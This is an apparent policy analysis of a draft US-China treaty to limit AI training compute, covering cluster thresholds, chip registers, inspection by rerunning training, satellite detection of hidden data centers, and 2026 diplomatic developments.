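They therefore need about 18 days for 10²² FLOP and five years for 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues more cautiously assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, which gives 7.3 days and two years. An unmonitored cluster could exceed the reporting threshold within weeks but would take years to train a model above the banned level of compute.

The limit on further training fits less well. The same 16 chips could train an existing model with another 10²³ FLOP in six months, or in 73 days on the more cautious assumption. The treaty would ban this training but leave the chips unmonitored.

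The treaty limit of 16 H100s is equivalent to about 253,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in American export rules. BIS's November 2026 limit on the computing power a foreign data center may supply to Chinese companies is 47 times as high. A single server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200s would exceed the treaty limit.

The draft also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the total in 16 H100s. If it limited only TPP, an owner could keep 106 H20s outside monitoring. Each H20 has at least 96 gigabytes of memory, so the memory limit reduces that to at most 13. The American rules of 2022 and 2023 had no memory limit.

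Chips count together if they are in one place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work jointly on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would own more than the limit.

### Whether the limit is far too low

Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would need about 500 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York law. Developers have released models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP since 2023, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale the treaty is meant to prevent. A critic could reasonably ask why the treaty should ban training runs a tenth of that size and not allow 64 unmonitored H100s, which would need more than a century to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

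The reply is that the cluster limit has to protect a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, not 10²⁶. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, 64 H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ threshold in six months.

The draft treaty sets the ban that low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes 10²⁶ today. The ban is also meant to stop development before a dangerous model exists. Once one does, governments would have to control the use of chips to run models as well as to train them.

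The uncertainty justifies some safety margin, but it does not justify choosing 10²⁴ in particular. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the cluster limit would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, so Article VIII bans research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train or more capable. The ban also covers research on better AI chips, new ways of making them, and methods for spreading training across small sites.

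Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number, but tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. How long the chip limit lasts therefore depends on a research ban, which is much harder to check than the number of chips.

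### Tracking every chip

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters above the limit, move them into declared facilities and register the type, number and location of their chips. It would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners would keep their property. Large data centers could stay where they are, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move into a shared facility, where their owners could use them remotely.

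The 120-day deadline conflicts with the draft's timetable for finding the chips. An appendix allows ten days for clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. Many small clusters would therefore still be unregistered when the deadline passed.

The draft treaty treats broken chips more strictly than the AI Diffusion Rule does. Under Article V, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify that it has been destroyed, so a company could not report smuggled chips as scrap and buy replacements.

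Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new chips from the factories that make the processors and high-bandwidth memory to the data center that installs them. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could normally trade AI chips with one another, but not with countries outside the treaty. Most of the production is in Taiwan, which China would not accept as a party. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

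### A council of two

Article III gives control of the treaty to an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto a decision by the technical staff. Sales of chipmaking equipment need the council's consent, even within one country. China could therefore block a delivery of ASML's machines to a factory in Arizona, and the United States could continue to keep them out of Shanghai.

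The veto weakens inspections most. Under Article X, a country could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site anywhere, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But that decision also needs consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. The draft does not adopt that rule, which would work even in a council of two because the suspected country would have only half the votes and could not stop an inspection alone.

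A veto would at least look suspicious, and each power would still have its spies and satellites. Article X forbids countries from interfering with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance, and requires them to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

If a country broke the treaty, the council could call for sanctions. If other measures failed, Article XII would let any member act alone on credible evidence, including by sabotaging a data center's computers or bombing it. Members could act against countries that never signed as well as against each other, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

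That is a stronger deterrent than a fine, but a strike on a data center in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat is much more credible against a small country than against either council member.

### How far the draft follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty

PauseAI and others had already proposed an AI agency like the IAEA. Scher and colleagues take more from nuclear policy, including the form of the NPT's preamble and the treaty's central bargain, under which countries that accept inspections may use the technology for peaceful purposes. In their version, members could run large AI clusters under supervision, while countries that stayed out could not buy the chips.

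The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them. This draft would hold its two most powerful members, the United States and China, to the same training limits as everyone else, so it would require more of them than the NPT required of the states that already had nuclear weapons.

The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea withdrew. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure with superintelligence would be a catastrophe. Article XV of their draft treaty therefore requires a country that wants to leave to give a year's notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government determined to leave would probably ignore that clause, as North Korea ignored UN sanctions, but expelling inspectors would quickly attract notice.

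### Four proposals and their thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found four that set thresholds. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. The conversions into H100s use the chip's 16-bit speed, and the last row assumes 40% utilization.

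| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Training licensed or monitored above | 10²² FLOP | none | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Clusters banned above | none | none | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |
| Clusters licensed or monitored above | 16 H100s | none | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |
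| Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the training ban | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | 8 years |

The threshold for Miotti's proposed ban is now a thousand times higher than the one he wanted before the Bletchley summit, although he would require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP. Both he and Aguirre would limit cluster size so that breaking the ban takes a long time. Miotti's largest permitted cluster would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and Aguirre's would need more than nine months.

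The last row matters most for enforcement because ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which is roughly the smallest data center that satellites can reliably find. A secret site of that size could break the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft in about three days, but its chips would be badly out of date before it reached 10²⁷ FLOP. A higher threshold is therefore much easier to enforce, but it permits more capable models, and better algorithms will make those models more capable still.

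### Checking what developers declare

Inspectors would have to check the chips they know about and find any they don't. Checking known chips is easier because inspectors can enter the buildings that house them. Article VII provides for cameras, resident inspectors, measurements of power use and network traffic, and reruns of part of the declared work.

The idea of repeating training comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). His scheme works roughly like this:

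1. Each chip occasionally records a short digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps the training data, the code and copies of the model saved at regular intervals during the run.
3. An inspector collects fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which declared training run each one came from.
4. The inspector takes a saved copy of the model, repeats the next stretch of training and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. Small differences are normal because chips do not always round numbers in the same way.

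The inspector needs to repeat only a little of the work. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 stretches and gives false records for 100 of them. If the inspector repeats 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%,

and the check costs about 3% as much as the original run.

Because repeating a declared run does not show what else the chips did, an inspector also has to compare the declared work with the site's capacity. In a day, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization perform about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the records account for only half of that, the other half is enough for an illegal run of 10²⁴ FLOP within six days. The fingerprints help because an undeclared run would leave some that match nothing in the records.

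Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer missed half of all violations, and if the layers really were independent, all six together would miss

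0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

In practice, the same government could interfere with several layers at once, because it controls access to the building and has power over the staff. Much of the equipment also still has to be built and tested against attack. Even so, with several layers, a flaw in one chip's security does not defeat the whole system.

It is harder to let a company run existing models while preventing it from training new ones. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does. But reinforcement learning now consists largely of a model generating attempts at problems, which looks like ordinary use. Slow connections would hinder this generation less than the training steps in between. Article VII also allows lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, where a government would have the best opportunity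 to cheat.

Koopmanschap and Barten still expect inspectors to be able to control declared sites, because inspectors could always cut the power if the other methods left too much doubt. That works technically, provided the host government allows it. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

A government could cooperate fully at its declared sites and train a banned model at a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden sites to be the first of the enforcement tasks they examined to fail as the treaty's limits get lower. The table combines their assessment with the training times that Scher and colleagues calculated. Those times are shorter than the ones in the previous table because they assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed.

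| Size in H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Can outsiders find it if nobody is hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Difficult, since it resembles other commercial buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | No distinctive sign from outside |

Cooling equipment makes a 10-megawatt data center recognizable. Its 10,000 H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need large chillers or cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 needs only packaged air conditioning of a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

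Some direct evidence also supports the 10-megawatt figure. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four small sites are too few to show exactly where detection begins to fail, and the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many ordinary buildings the program mistook for data centers, which would determine how many places inspectors had to visit.

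They acknowledge that the figure rests on this one analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but it doesn't establish the smallest site that a government could find. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites with more effort and secret methods.

The 10-megawatt figure also measures electrical power, while the treaty limits computing power. As chips become more efficient, 10 megawatts will support more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to ban research into more efficient AI chips.

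Electricity records can help, but other large buildings also draw steady power day and night. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, which was probably an undercount. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, as well as smelters, chemical plants and large hospitals. Inspectors have to visit a suspicious site to find out what is inside. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, though the council could raise that number.

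All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government is, outsiders cannot rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They describe this range as very uncertain. With 100,000 H100s, a government could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, so outsiders cannot rule out secret training on the scale of recent frontier models, as well as small violations of a strict limit.

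### Counting chips by their owners

Sales records also help estimate how much computing power could be hidden. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

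That limit assumes the known owners' chips are where they should be. Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so if 100,000 were missing, that would be only 2% of its stock, and an auditor would need a very accurate inventory to notice. Smuggled chips also do not appear in their holders' records. The draft relies partly on interviews, undercover operations and whistleblowers to find these chips.

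Large secret projects need many people to build and run them, which increases the chance that somebody talks. Because smaller projects involve fewer people and leave less paperwork, this method becomes less effective at the same project sizes as satellite detection does.

If production tracking worked, inspectors would only have to find hidden chips once, when the treaty began, because no new ones would reach secret sites. The hidden stock would then shrink slowly as chips failed, and it would matter less relative to new hardware. This relative decline would not help much with a ban set at a fixed amount of computation, because 10,000 old H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP as quickly in 2030 as they can today.

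Governments have solved this kind of problem before by limiting a treaty to what they could check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could similarly begin with sites above 10 megawatts and extend to smaller ones as detection improved. This narrower treaty would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent even one secret project from succeeding, but each side could check much more of it without the other's help.

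### What each power would gain and lose

The draft's main reason for signing is the fear that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, in which case neither the United States nor China would gain by building it first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint treaty would end advanced Chinese training runs, which American export controls can only delay.

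In return, the United States would give up most of its advantage. The Institute for Progress put America's lead in training compute at about 16-fold, but that lead would matter little for training if both countries had to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP. American companies would still have more chips for running models, but they would have to stop developing the products behind several hundred billion dollars of annual investment.

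China would gain more in the short term. Trade in AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, which would be hard to reconcile with the American limits on sales to China. But the ban on hardware research would stop Huawei from designing better chips and SMIC from improving its manufacturing. Both would stay well behind NVIDIA and TSMC, a position Beijing has spent years trying to escape.

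China would also have to show American inspectors its data centers, including any smuggled chips inside. If China eventually learned to make enough advanced chips at home, a threat to cut off its supply would no longer give it much reason to stay in the treaty.

Even a government that wanted to comply could fail to enforce the rules at home. In the 2010s, local officials in northern China under-reported pollution to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials in a province that had attracted a large AI company might likewise under-report the company's chips to a chip register. The US government might have to compensate owners for chips it took, and courts could strike down parts of the research ban as a violation of free speech.

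### "Joint guardrails"

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign the whole treaty at once. They describe one possible path that begins with joint declarations and secure lines of communication. The United States and China would then exchange yearly reports on the location and capacity of their large data centers, and notify each other of large training runs. Negotiations on the ban would come later.

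The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean that it is about the systems Scher and colleagues want to ban.

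After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement Bessent described. The agreement also concerns how armies make decisions, and neither country could check that by counting the other's chips.

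The next day, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The proposal was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. But he also said he would keep pushing for more data centers in the United States, and that he wanted to sell China only older chips, or perhaps none. VOA reports that in Shenzhen that week he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation", a phrase that describes much of the draft treaty.

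Some people in the industry and in Congress want to go much further. Tens of thousands of people, including AI researchers, signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of such systems. In response, according to VOA, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said Congress must urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but she did not say how anyone would check that China had paused too.

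The United States and China could exchange lists of their data center locations as a realistic first safeguard, which might already have been possible at the Bletchley summit. Each could use its own satellites to check the other's list for missing sites above about 10 megawatts, though China would still be reluctant to show Washington how well the chip controls were working.
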